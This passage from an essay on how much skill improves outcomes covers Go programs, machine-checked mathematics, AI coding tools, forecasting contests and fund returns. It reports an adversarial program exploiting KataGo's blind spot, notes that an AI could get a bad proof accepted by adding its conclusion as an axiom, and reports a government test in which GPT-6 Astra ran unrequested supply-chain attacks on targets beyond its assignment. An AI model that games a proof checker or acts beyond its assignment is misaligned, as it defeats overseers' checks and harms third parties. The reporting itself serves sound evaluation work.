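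Before the match, some analysts had suggested that a human might need six stones, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Shin's victory makes that look too pessimistic, at least for him. But three games are weak evidence, because a player with only a 30 percent chance of winning each game would win such a series about 22 percent of the time. Shin also said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones.

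According to Morse, the organizers also limited KataGo by not letting it calculate during Shin's time or fully use its handicap mode, which chooses more aggressive moves. FineArt, another strong program, wins about 90 percent of its online games against professionals who get the same two-stone handicap, but those games are casual and the humans have only a minute per move. As in chess, the value of a head start depends on how much time the human has to defend it.

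Park Jung-sang, a professional who commented on the match, told The Korea Times that even three stones would have been difficult if people had not spent ten years learning from AI. The gap between a machine and the best human can therefore shrink because the human improves.

Morse believes that KataGo is within one stone, or about 14 points, of perfect play. If so, perfect play is perhaps three or four stones stronger than the best human, and KataGo has already closed most of that gap. His evidence is that strong programs, including two copies of KataGo, can barely beat one another. The programs share the same blind spots, which makes this evidence less convincing.

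### KataGo's hidden weakness

Researchers found one of those blind spots by training another program to beat KataGo. Lantz and Morse write that KataGo misjudged which stones would live or die when one group surrounded another. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) reports that attacking programs of this kind won over 99 percent of games when KataGo chose its moves without looking ahead, and more than 97 percent when it looked ahead to some extent.

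By Elo's formula, an opponent that wins 97 percent of the time is about 600 points stronger. But these programs had learned to exploit particular flaws in KataGo, so their results against it are weak evidence of how well they would do against anybody else. Morse adds that the trick was easy for people to understand and that anyone could have used it. Somebody who would lose badly to KataGo in a normal game might therefore have beaten it, and a single rating can't represent this, just as it can't represent rock-paper-scissors.

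KataGo's developers responded by training it on the kinds of positions it had misjudged. Morse says the most obvious forms of the attack no longer work. The developers had used a similar method before, on a famously hard Go problem. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* explains that KataGo played practice games from positions in the problem without being given the moves human experts thought best.

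This kind of training can repair a flaw only after somebody has found it. Morse expects that many other flaws remain, although most would be harder for a person to understand and use. He thinks looking for them is rather pointless because KataGo can learn to avoid each one. That is reasonable in Go, where a newly discovered flaw leads to a lost game and the players can start another, but it would be less reassuring if the first loss did lasting damage.

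Shin did not use the known weakness in his match, so his wins reflect ordinary playing strength. The attacking programs showed how badly KataGo could do against an opponent that had studied it closely. KataGo's rating, which measures its average result against normal opponents, was almost no indication of this.

### What the rules hold fixed

Chess and Go players agree in advance on the rules, the goal and the starting position, and afterwards on who won. A losing player can't recruit an ally, buy more pieces or persuade the referee to change the result. Any advantage has to come from better moves, so these games show what skill can do when players have almost no other way to win.

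Handicap matches change the starting position only slightly. A rook is about an eighth of a chess army by the usual count of piece values, and two stones are worth 18 points on a Go board with 361 places to play. These matches therefore show that great skill can overcome a modest shortage of resources if the other side makes mistakes, but not whether it could overcome a rival with ten times the money or soldiers. Kaufman's conversion between pawns and rating points has no obvious equivalent outside chess.

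Games also allow far more practice than most of life does. Leela's odds programs had played more than a million games online by December 2025, and their operators could adjust them after seeing what worked.

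## Machine-checked results in mathematics and software

Mathematicians can also try again as often as they like, and unlike chess players, they have no opponent and work on a problem that stays the same. Chance may determine who has the right idea first, but not whether a proof is valid. These features make mathematics the clearest case outside games where results improve sharply with skill.

Mathematics is also a *verifiable domain*, a field where people can check a proposed answer easily and reliably. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes most people a while, but anyone with a calculator can confirm in seconds that 83 × 97 works.

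### Trying again until it works

If a solver has a chance *p* of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is 1 percent, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 100 attempts will produce at least one success 63 percent of the time, and 500 attempts will do so more than 99 percent of the time.

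Making 500 attempts helps only if somebody can recognize the right answer. About five will be right, so picking one at random would still succeed only 1 percent of the time. The checking also has to be very reliable. If a checker accepts every correct proof but also one in a hundred wrong ones, about five wrong proofs will pass along with the five right ones.

Retries can partly make up for a lack of skill. A solver with a 10 percent chance per attempt needs 44 attempts to be 99 percent sure of success, and a solver with a 1 percent chance needs 459, which may be practical if each attempt takes few resources. Retries don't help a solver that has no chance of success, so extra skill matters most when it raises that chance above zero.

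### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematicians usually check a proof by reading it, which takes experts a lot of time. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes First Proof, a contest that tests AI systems on problems from mathematicians' unpublished research. In its second round, thirty referees reviewed 39 proofs written in ordinary prose, two or three to each proof.

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant that lets a computer do this checking. The user writes a claim and its proof in Lean's formal language. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the user starts from the definition of an even number as twice some whole number. The two numbers are then 2*a* and 2*b*, and the user must show that their sum is also twice some whole number. The user supplies *a* + *b* as that number, and Lean checks that 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*).

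Longer proofs contain many such steps and can use any theorem in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. A small program at the core of Lean, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier theorems.

An AI system might still get a bad proof accepted, for example by adding the conclusion as a new axiom or changing a definition so that the claim becomes trivial. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore use Comparator, a stricter checker maintained by the organization that develops Lean. It compares the submission with a trusted copy of the claim, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and runs the whole proof through the kernel again. Users must still trust the kernel and Comparator, but they don't have to trust the solver or even understand the proof.

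### Olympiad scores and later research

Mathematicians' careers offer evidence about the return to skill among humans. Each year, the International Mathematical Olympiad gives some of the world's best high-school students six problems worth seven points each. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) followed all 4,710 participants from 1981 to 2000 and recorded their doctorates, publications, citations and honors.

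After adjusting for country and year, Agarwal and Gaule found that each extra point was associated with a 1 percentage point higher chance of earning a mathematics doctorate, 2.6 percent more publications and 4.3 percent more citations. If these effects compound, a student who scored 11 points (about one standard deviation) higher than another would have about a third more publications and nearly 60 percent more citations. These students were already among the best in their countries, so range restriction should have made the link look weaker than it is.

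The differences were largest for the highest honors. A gold medalist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, perhaps the most famous prize in mathematics, as someone with a doctorate from a top-ten program. This comparison depends on a handful of winners, and the medal's age limit of 40 favors people who excel early. Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2024), in *Finding Young Einsteins*, used 126 scientific prizes instead and found that one gold medalist in 56 had won a prize, compared with about one silver medalist in 150 and one graduate in 862 from Caltech, which had the best record of the ten universities they examined.

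A medal might itself help a career by impressing universities. In their *Online Appendix*, Agarwal and Gaule compared students who barely reached the medal cutoff with those who narrowly missed it. They found no clear effect on later careers, but the estimates were imprecise.

Skill did not explain most of the differences between careers. Scores, country and year together accounted for about 14 percent of the variation in publications (on a logarithmic scale). Only 22 percent of participants earned a doctorate in mathematics, so the results partly reflect who stayed in the field. Participants from low-income countries published 34 percent less than those from high-income countries with the same score. A very able student may need a good university and enough money to stay in research.

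### Open problems and AI

In mid-2024, high-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI systems, according to *FrontierMath* by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. Its FrontierMath benchmark consists of very hard problems with known answers, and AI models solved less than 2 percent of them when it first appeared. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) covers Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, where the best score rose from about 5 percent in July 2025 to 97.6 percent in September 2026. Epoch AI corrected the problems in between, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but the corrections could hardly account for such a large rise.

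Open problems are a harder test because nobody knows the answers, and a model is less likely to be repeating its training data. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the model had found solutions other people had already published.

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, created a benchmark with Tom Adamczewski. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026, looking for difficult and interesting ones whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a leading journal. The researchers gave each of five AI models one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and accepted only Lean proofs. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two of the conjectures, and the other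 four models settled none.

Astra also disproved a third conjecture in that run, but the attempt cost $405 and therefore didn't count. Erdős posed the problem around 1931 and called it perhaps his first serious one. It concerns sets of whole numbers, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, in which every selection of numbers has a different total. Doubling each time produces such a set, and Erdős conjectured that no other method could make the largest number smaller by more than a fixed factor. Astra found a construction that, for large enough sets, makes it smaller by any chosen factor.

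Adamczewski and Bloom then let Astra try again, often with a larger budget. Astra settled one conjecture in all six attempts, another in all four, the one from 1931 in two of four, and two more in one of three attempts each. It failed in all 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the 14 successes would have been spread over about a dozen conjectures instead of five. The chance per attempt must therefore have been high for a few conjectures and close to zero for most of the rest. The five solutions cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 each, compared with roughly $10,000 each in the original test.

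A stronger solver may succeed where repeated attempts by a weaker one fail. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by October 29, many of them by a newer OpenAI model. Astra had repeatedly failed to settle 56 of the 68, so at least five of the 17 must be among those it failed on.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Many of the new solutions came from 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published on October 6, 2026. An unreleased model produced them, and OpenAI grouped them into 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. If each family answers one of those problems, about 9 percent of the attempts led to a published result. An average result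 used as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

About 42 percent of the main results in OpenAI's math papers came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. OpenAI said its own audit had found the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts. Lean would reject a proof that depended on a sign error, so the main concern is the results without a Lean proof.

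Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious. He wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Other mathematicians differed on the quality of the writing. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI slop, but Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at cited earlier work better than previous AI-written papers had.

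The manuscripts are strong evidence that AI can solve many open problems, because hundreds of their results have Lean proofs or may soon have them. They are weaker evidence about how often it succeeds, since OpenAI chose the problems and decided which results to publish.

### What Lean cannot check

Lean has so far confirmed about 150 main results, assuming one per family. Even for these, the kernel checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement. People still have to decide whether that statement expresses the question they had in mind.

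Erdős's problem 741 concerns the density of a set of whole numbers, which is roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to it. Mathematicians define this share in several ways. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier AI system that disproved one part of the problem under one definition and proved it under another, while a third version remains open. That system settled nine formal statements from seven problems but unambiguously solved only four of the problems. For the new benchmark, Bloom reviewed every statement that software had translated into Lean.

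A correct argument can also fail the test because it depends on well-known results that are not yet in Mathlib, and proving those in Lean may take more work than the argument itself. Scores on the benchmark may therefore understate how much mathematics the models can do.

Proof checkers can't identify which problems are worth solving. Bloom had criticized earlier claims about Erdős problems because many of the solved problems were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques. Adamczewski and Bloom also cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that working out what to prove is often much harder than proving it. An AI system could solve many more problems as its skill increased and still depend on people to choose them.

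Mathematicians also want to understand why a theorem is true. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague found OpenAI's paper on one of his favorite problems unintelligible. Bloom had to reinterpret Astra's answer to the 1931 problem in terms of lattices (regular grids of points) before it seemed natural to him.

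A theorem by itself gives its discoverer little power. Mathematics has uses in cryptography and weather simulation, but someone must find the use, build the product and get other people to adopt it. Anyone can use a published theorem, including the discoverer's rivals. Superhuman mathematical skill would therefore bring a decisive advantage only if whoever had it could turn it into power outside mathematics.

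### Writing code and shipping software

Software has more direct economic value than mathematics. A computer can check whether a program runs and passes its tests, but not whether anyone will want to use it.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. Comparing developers within the same year would have been misleading, because many who seemed not to use AI might have been using it privately.

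The table shows how much each kind of output rose 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, while an interactive agent writes and edits code alongside the developer.

| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | +11% | +65% |
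| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | +10% | +20% |

Demirer and colleagues added up the effects of all the tools, including agents that work on their own, and found increases of 180 percent in commits and 30 percent in releases. Releases rose by 29 percent for users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but by close to zero for users of the two other interactive agents.

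These estimates come from observing developers who chose to adopt the tools, perhaps just as they were starting a busy period. Adopting Docker, a popular non-AI tool, was associated with a lasting 23 percent rise in commits. Even if busy periods caused all of that rise, an effect of that size would explain only a small part of the increase after developers adopted AI agents.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to weak links, meaning stages where people still do the work and have not become any faster. Somebody must review the extra code, combine it with the rest of the project and decide when to release it. They fitted a simple model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If the previous stage produces *x* times as much as before and human effort stays the same, the model implies that the next stage produces

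(0.75*x*^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

times as much. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, for which the formula predicts a 54 percent rise in files changed. The actual rise was 51 percent. If *x* became infinite, the next stage would still rise by only 59 percent. Applying the formula at every stage, unlimited free code would raise releases by less than 10 percent.

The return to coding skill is flat here, even though there is no opponent, there is little noise, and code could be much better. The return could become steeper if AI took over the later stages too. Interactive agents already raised the number of files, commits and pull requests by more than the formula predicts from their effect on lines of code, probably because they help with those stages directly. Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylized, so the exact limits matter less than the pattern.

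They also examined whether more software reached users. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise, and the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79 to 86 percent. Downloads of new Android apps were also roughly flat, and downloads of new Chrome extensions kept falling.

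The extra apps may be worse. Or they may be just as good but compete for the same limited attention, in which case better coding would mostly move users from one app to another. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell these explanations apart. Their data also leave out software that companies build for their own use, where any gains would not appear in an app store.

Skill at breaking into computers has a clearer test, since an intruder either gets in or doesn't, and success directly affects other people. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests AI models on simulated attacks. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports on a test in which the institute switched off Astra's cybersecurity safeguards. Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the earlier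 GPT-5.6 Sol. It was a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with programs or components that the victims rely on. Because the attack was simulated, the test doesn't show how often real defenders would have noticed and stopped it.

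## Forecasting contests and the limits of prediction

Unlike a mathematician, who can keep trying until a proof works, a forecaster has to answer before anyone knows what will happen. Some events may be impossible to predict, however clever the forecaster. Physicists can prove this for certain simple systems, but researchers can only estimate the limits of prediction for elections, wars and the course of people's lives, mostly by seeing how well the best forecasters do.

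### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) calculates how far ahead anyone could predict the ball's motion in a simplified pinball machine. The machine has three round disks, each with a radius of 2 centimeters and at least 5 centimeters from the others. The ball bounces between the disks without friction, and the player tries to keep it between them for as long as possible.

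When two balls approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance *d* apart, they strike the curved edge at slightly different places and bounce off in slightly different directions. If the disk has radius *R*, the angle between their new paths is at least 2*d*/*R* radians. After traveling a distance *L* to the next disk, the balls are at least 2*Ld*/*R* apart. With *L* = 5 and *R* = 2, the distance between them grows at least fivefold with every bounce, so after *N* bounces it is at least 5^*N* × *d*.

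Suppose the player misplaces the ball by the width of an atom, about a ten-billionth of a meter. After 12 bounces, the error is 5^12 times as large, or 2.4 centimeters. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have hit the middle of the next disk might miss it. Heninger treats an atom's width as the finest precision possible and concludes that even an arbitrarily intelligent player could not predict more than 12 bounces. Quantum mechanics would allow much greater precision for an object as heavy as a pinball, so 12 is not a strict limit.

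Even so, better measurement helps surprisingly little. A prediction becomes useless once the error reaches some size *D*, such as the radius of a disk. Setting 5^*N* × *d* equal to *D* and solving for *N* gives

*N* = ln(*D*/*d*) / ln 5.

The number of predictable bounces therefore rises only with the logarithm of precision. Placing the ball five times as precisely adds one predictable bounce, so a millionfold improvement adds fewer than nine. A player who can place the ball to within a thousandth of a millimeter can predict about six bounces, and someone ten thousand times as precise can predict about twelve.

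Other chaotic systems follow the same pattern, but the limit on prediction is measured in time instead of bounces. Heninger and Johnson report that weather simulations are useful for about 10 days, after which a location's historical averages predict its weather better. Each doubling of precision extends the forecast by the same short period, so forecasters must improve their instruments enormously to gain a few days.

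### Steering instead of predicting

Some people are still much better at pinball than others. Heninger explains that professionals catch the ball with the flippers and aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them, so it rarely enters the chaotic part of the machine. Skill therefore depends less on prediction, because a player can score very highly without knowing where the ball would go after 12 bounces off the disks.

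A player could also steer the ball. If she could measure its position and nudge it after every bounce, the error would grow only fivefold between corrections, and she would never need to predict more than one bounce ahead. Engineers similarly hold the turbulent plasma in experimental fusion reactors in place by rapidly adjusting magnetic fields. The sensitivity that makes a chaotic system hard to predict can even help someone control it, since a small push now has a large effect later. But steering requires constant access to the system, and it becomes much harder if a rival is pushing too.

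Many good plans don't require long-range prediction. A city can build a flood barrier without knowing which year the next severe storm will come, as long as it knows roughly how often such storms happen. Heninger and Johnson accept that people can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system when they can't predict its exact path, although in some systems the statistics also change unpredictably.

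Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain could make people harder for a superintelligence to manipulate. It might, but a good salesperson doesn't need to predict what a customer will say, because she can respond to each answer as it comes. The pinball calculation therefore shows a limit on what an intelligent agent can foresee much more clearly than a limit on what it can achieve.

### Measuring how predictable people are

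Social scientists have no equation like Heninger's for human affairs. They can instead give a forecaster as much data as possible and measure the remaining error. A common measure is *R*², the share of the squared error that a forecaster removes compared with guessing the average every time. An *R*² of 0 means the forecaster did no better than that guess, and 1 means every prediction was exactly right.

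Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to predict how many times Twitter users would repost a link. They collected 852 million tweets from February 2015, fitted their models to the first three weeks and tested them on the last. Models that used only information about the content had an *R*² below 0.05. Basic facts about the person who posted the link, such as the number of followers, gave nearly 0.2. Adding how often people had reposted that person's earlier tweets raised the figure to 0.42, or to 0.48 for tweets with complete information.

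The poster's past success alone was almost as useful for prediction as all the information combined. Martin and colleagues took this as a sign that much of the remaining variation was random. But they described each link by fairly crude facts, such as its website, its subject and the words in its title. A model that also used finer details, such as whether a joke was funny, might have done better.

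Martin and colleagues therefore also simulated a network of 7 million users, in which they knew everything except whether each person would happen to pass a post on. When all posts were equally contagious, the best possible *R*² was 0.93. When contagiousness varied by just 15 percent from post to post, it fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster knew exactly how contagious each post was. More contagious posts spread further and more erratically, which probably explains the fall. The simulation shows how small chance events can together set a low limit on forecasting accuracy. It can't establish that real reposting works this way, since they built the chance events into the model.

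*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which researchers tried to predict outcomes in people's lives. The organizers used a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. They gave participants 12,942 pieces of information about each of 4,242 families, nearly all from before the child turned ten. Participants also saw six outcomes at age 15 for half the families and had to predict them for the rest. These outcomes included the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

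None of the 160 teams that submitted valid predictions did well. The best *R*² was about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An *R*² of 0.2 means that the typical error was only about 11 percent smaller than if the team had guessed the average every time. A simple model that used four facts, three about the mother at the child's birth and one about the child or family when the child was nine, did only slightly worse than the best team and better than many others.

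Salganik and colleagues also found that the teams' predictions were much closer to one another than to the truth. This is strong evidence that better analysis could extract little more from the data, but weaker evidence that the children's lives were unpredictable. The teams had only about 2,100 families to learn from when working out how thousands of facts affected the outcomes, and the organizers had removed genetic and geographic information to protect privacy. The survey also didn't cover everything relevant. A parent's layoff might depend on an employer's finances, for example, and someone with access to the company's accounts might have predicted it without being any better at statistics.

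### Superforecasters

Forecasters in a tournament about world events can look for any information they like. In Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, did better than the experts. But in later tournaments, he and his colleagues found a small group of people, whom they called superforecasters, who predicted unusually well year after year.

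Tournaments often average the Brier score over many questions, and a lower score is better. Suppose a forecaster gives ten events a 90 percent chance each, and nine of them happen. Each of the nine adds (1 − 0.9)², or 0.01, and the one that didn't happen adds 0.9², or 0.81. The total is 0.90, for an average of 0.09. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

Superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to a finding published in 2015 by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues and described in the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Regular forecasters were therefore well short of the limit of what can be predicted 60 days ahead, although no one could have known this from their results alone.

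Knowing more about a subject seems to help forecasters less than one might expect. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in a tournament on long-term risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Perhaps both groups were close to the limit of what can be predicted, or the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' method helped about equally.

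### AI against human forecasters

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained human forecasters, especially teams. Two organizations have run the main tests of this prediction. Metaculus, a forecasting website, lets AI systems, or bots, compete with people. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which gives AI systems new questions and compares their forecasts with those of superforecasters.

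The results below come from *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's tests; the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*; the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*; and the Hindustan Times.

| Contest | Human side | AI side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus comparisons, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | Team of professional forecasters | Team of the best bots | Humans ahead in all four quarters, by 9 to 20 points |
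| ForecastBench, all questions, July 2026 | Median of 39 superforecasters | Cassi AI's system | No statistically clear difference |
| ForecastBench, market questions, August 2026 | Median of 39 superforecasters | Cassi AI's system | AI ahead, 76.6 to 75.6 |
| Metaculus Cup, summer 2026 | Individual entrants | Individual bots | AI systems first, second and fifth |

The Metaculus comparisons are the closest match to Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because both sides were teams and answered the same questions. Chance could plausibly explain the humans' lead in only one of the four quarters. The lead was larger in the last quarter than in the first, but these comparisons are more than a year old and AI has improved a lot since. In May 2026, the best single model still trailed the professionals by about 16 points on a separate Metaculus leaderboard. If progress continued at its past rate, the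 best model would catch up around June 2027.

Projections of when AI will overtake human forecasters are rough. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could overtake the combined forecast of its ordinary users by April. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the bots were close in May but not yet ahead.

ForecastBench includes dataset questions and market questions. Software generates the dataset questions from records such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts. AI systems matched superforecasters on these in May 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute points out that AI systems are well suited to looking up large amounts of data. The market questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and similar websites. They more often require judgment about something that has never happened before. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller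 ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models.

If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate overall, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one about 41 percent of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore describes the result as parity rather than a win for AI. The superforecasters also made their predictions only once, in July 2024, so the newer AI systems answered different questions and the institute had to adjust the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters, objects to comparing AI systems that keep improving with a human record that has not been updated. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

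The median forecast of 39 people is harder to beat than a typical superforecaster's, because individual mistakes partly cancel out. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* objected that comparing a single model with a crowd was unfair to the model. This objection applies less to Cassi's system, which also combines several forecasts.

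On market questions, ForecastBench shows participants the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due, which is in effect a forecast by the people betting there. Dominus compared 527 entries with the simple rule of submitting that price, and 442 were clearly less accurate. None clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

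ForecastBench's own basic models scored 51.5 on its index without the market price and 68.1 with it. Always answering 50 percent would score 50, and copying the price would score about 70.9, so most of these models' accuracy came from the market. The superforecasters also saw the prices, so this doesn't make the comparison unfair, but matching them on these questions doesn't show that AI could replace the people whose bets set the price.

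The Metaculus Cup result is more impressive in one way, because AI systems beat people who were competing at the same time. Hundreds of entrants predicted, for example, the price of crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a cruise ship. The winning bot's creator, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours on it and beat four companies that had together raised more than $15 million.

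The cup was still an easier test than a contest with a team. The Hindustan Times notes that the cup's human entrants are not necessarily the world's best. Many also answer few questions. In the spring 2026 cup, one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd out of 1,130. Only 54 people had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot also ranked 33rd among them. The cup also rewards entrants for staying close to the right answer as long as possible, which favors a bot that can update its forecasts day and night. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, likens such results to exhibition matches.

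Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has therefore held, but only narrowly. AI has beaten individual forecasters and roughly matched an old record from a group of superforecasters. None of these contests compared a 2026 system with a live team of trained humans with good tools, the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor care about most. Such a team could also use AI. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which help from GPT-4 Turbo, a much older model, made forecasts 24 to 28 percent more accurate.

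### How close is the ceiling?

A narrow win doesn't show how much better anyone could do. On the 57 resolved market questions from their round, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083. If an AI scored 0.078 on the same questions and the irreducible error were 0.07, the AI would have closed 38 percent of the gap between the superforecasters and the best possible score, and no later system could improve on it by much. If the irreducible error were 0.02, the AI would have closed only 8 percent of the gap, and a later system might beat the superforecasters by much more.

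The choice of questions also affects how far a better forecaster can outscore others. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100 percent. If an event's true probability is 97 percent, a perfect forecaster can expect a score of 0.029 and someone who says 95 percent can expect 0.030. Superhuman forecasters could not score much better on such questions, even if they were much better at harder ones.

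Further progress in AI forecasting should help to show where the limit of prediction lies. If AI scores keep improving well beyond those of the best human teams, humans were not near the limit. If many systems level off at about the same score despite better models and more data, a limit becomes more likely. But the systems could also level off together because they share training data and copy the same market prices, and so make the same mistakes, just as the Fragile Families teams agreed with one another without being right.

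The contests leave out some of the most useful questions. The cup covers only four months, and Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, believes that humans still forecast better than AI over periods of years, although nobody has tested this rigorously. Governments also want to know how a policy would change the future. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

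AI forecasts are much cheaper than human ones, even if they are no more accurate. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to the Hindustan Times, while the company FutureSearch produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars. An organization could therefore ask for thousands of forecasts that it would never have paid people to make, and update them every day.

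## Track records of investors and funds

An entrant in ForecastBench could score well just by copying a market's price, but an investor earns extra profit only from forecasts that differ from the price and turn out to be more accurate.

### How prices absorb skill

Unlike a good chess move, a good investment gets worse when other people discover it. Suppose a share trades at $50 and an analyst works out that it is worth $60. Her buying pushes the price close to $60, so another analyst who reaches the same correct conclusion a day later makes almost nothing.

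Cochrane and Moskowitz explain in *Luck versus Skill* that if prices already reflect public information, fund managers who use only that information can't earn special returns. An investor therefore needs an edge over other able traders, not just over the average person.

Investing must still offer some reward for skill. The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that if prices reflected everything anyone could find out, nobody would pay for research, and prices would then stop reflecting that information. Traders must therefore earn enough from research, on average, to cover its cost, and those who do it better or more cheaply than others can earn more.

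Active investors, who try to beat the market instead of holding all of it, also face a limit on what they can win as a group. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, point out that if passive investors get the market's return, active investors must also get it on average before costs. One active investor's gain is then another's loss. Berk and van Binsbergen (2014), in *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry*, reply that professional funds could still win as a group at the expense of amateurs. Even passive investors have to trade at some point, and may do so with someone who knows more.

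### What luck alone would produce

Among thousands of funds, some will have excellent records by chance. Fama and French estimated how many by studying 3,156 American funds from January 1984 to September 2006. For each, they calculated *alpha*, the average return beyond that of a passive portfolio with similar exposure to the market, small companies and cheap shares.

They then subtracted each fund's alpha from its monthly returns. This created an imaginary history in which every fund was exactly as good as its benchmark but had returns that varied as much as before. They drew 273 months at random from this history, allowing repeats, and calculated how good each fund would have looked. They did this 10,000 times.

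The table compares the simulations with the real records. Each number is an alpha divided by its standard error, so 2 means a lead twice as large as its typical error.

| Fund's rank | Simulated, no true alpha | Actual, after fees | Actual, before fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | −1.71 | −2.84 | −2.19 |
| Median | −0.01 | −0.62 | −0.06 |
| 90th percentile | 1.30 | 1.01 | 1.59 |
| 95th percentile | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.04 |
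| 99th percentile | 2.45 | 2.47 | 3.03 |

After fees, the real funds did worse than the simulated ones at almost every percentile. The fund at the 90th percentile beat its benchmark by more than 3.3 percent a year, but the 90th-percentile fund did even better in about 90 percent of the simulations. Fama and French concluded that most funds with positive alphas after fees were just lucky. Only about the top 3 percent did as well as they would have if every manager had just enough skill to earn back the fees.

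Before fees, the best funds did better and the worst did worse than luck would predict, so some of the difference between them came from skill. Fama and French added varying amounts of skill to the simulations and got the best match when true alphas had a standard deviation of about 1.25 percentage points a year. The average standard error of a fund's alpha was 3.4 points. By the method used for sports leagues, skill would account for only about 12 percent of the variation in these funds' records, which lasted about nine years on average. Swedroe's *Sorting Luck From Skill* cites research that similarly found about 92 percent of the variation to be noise.

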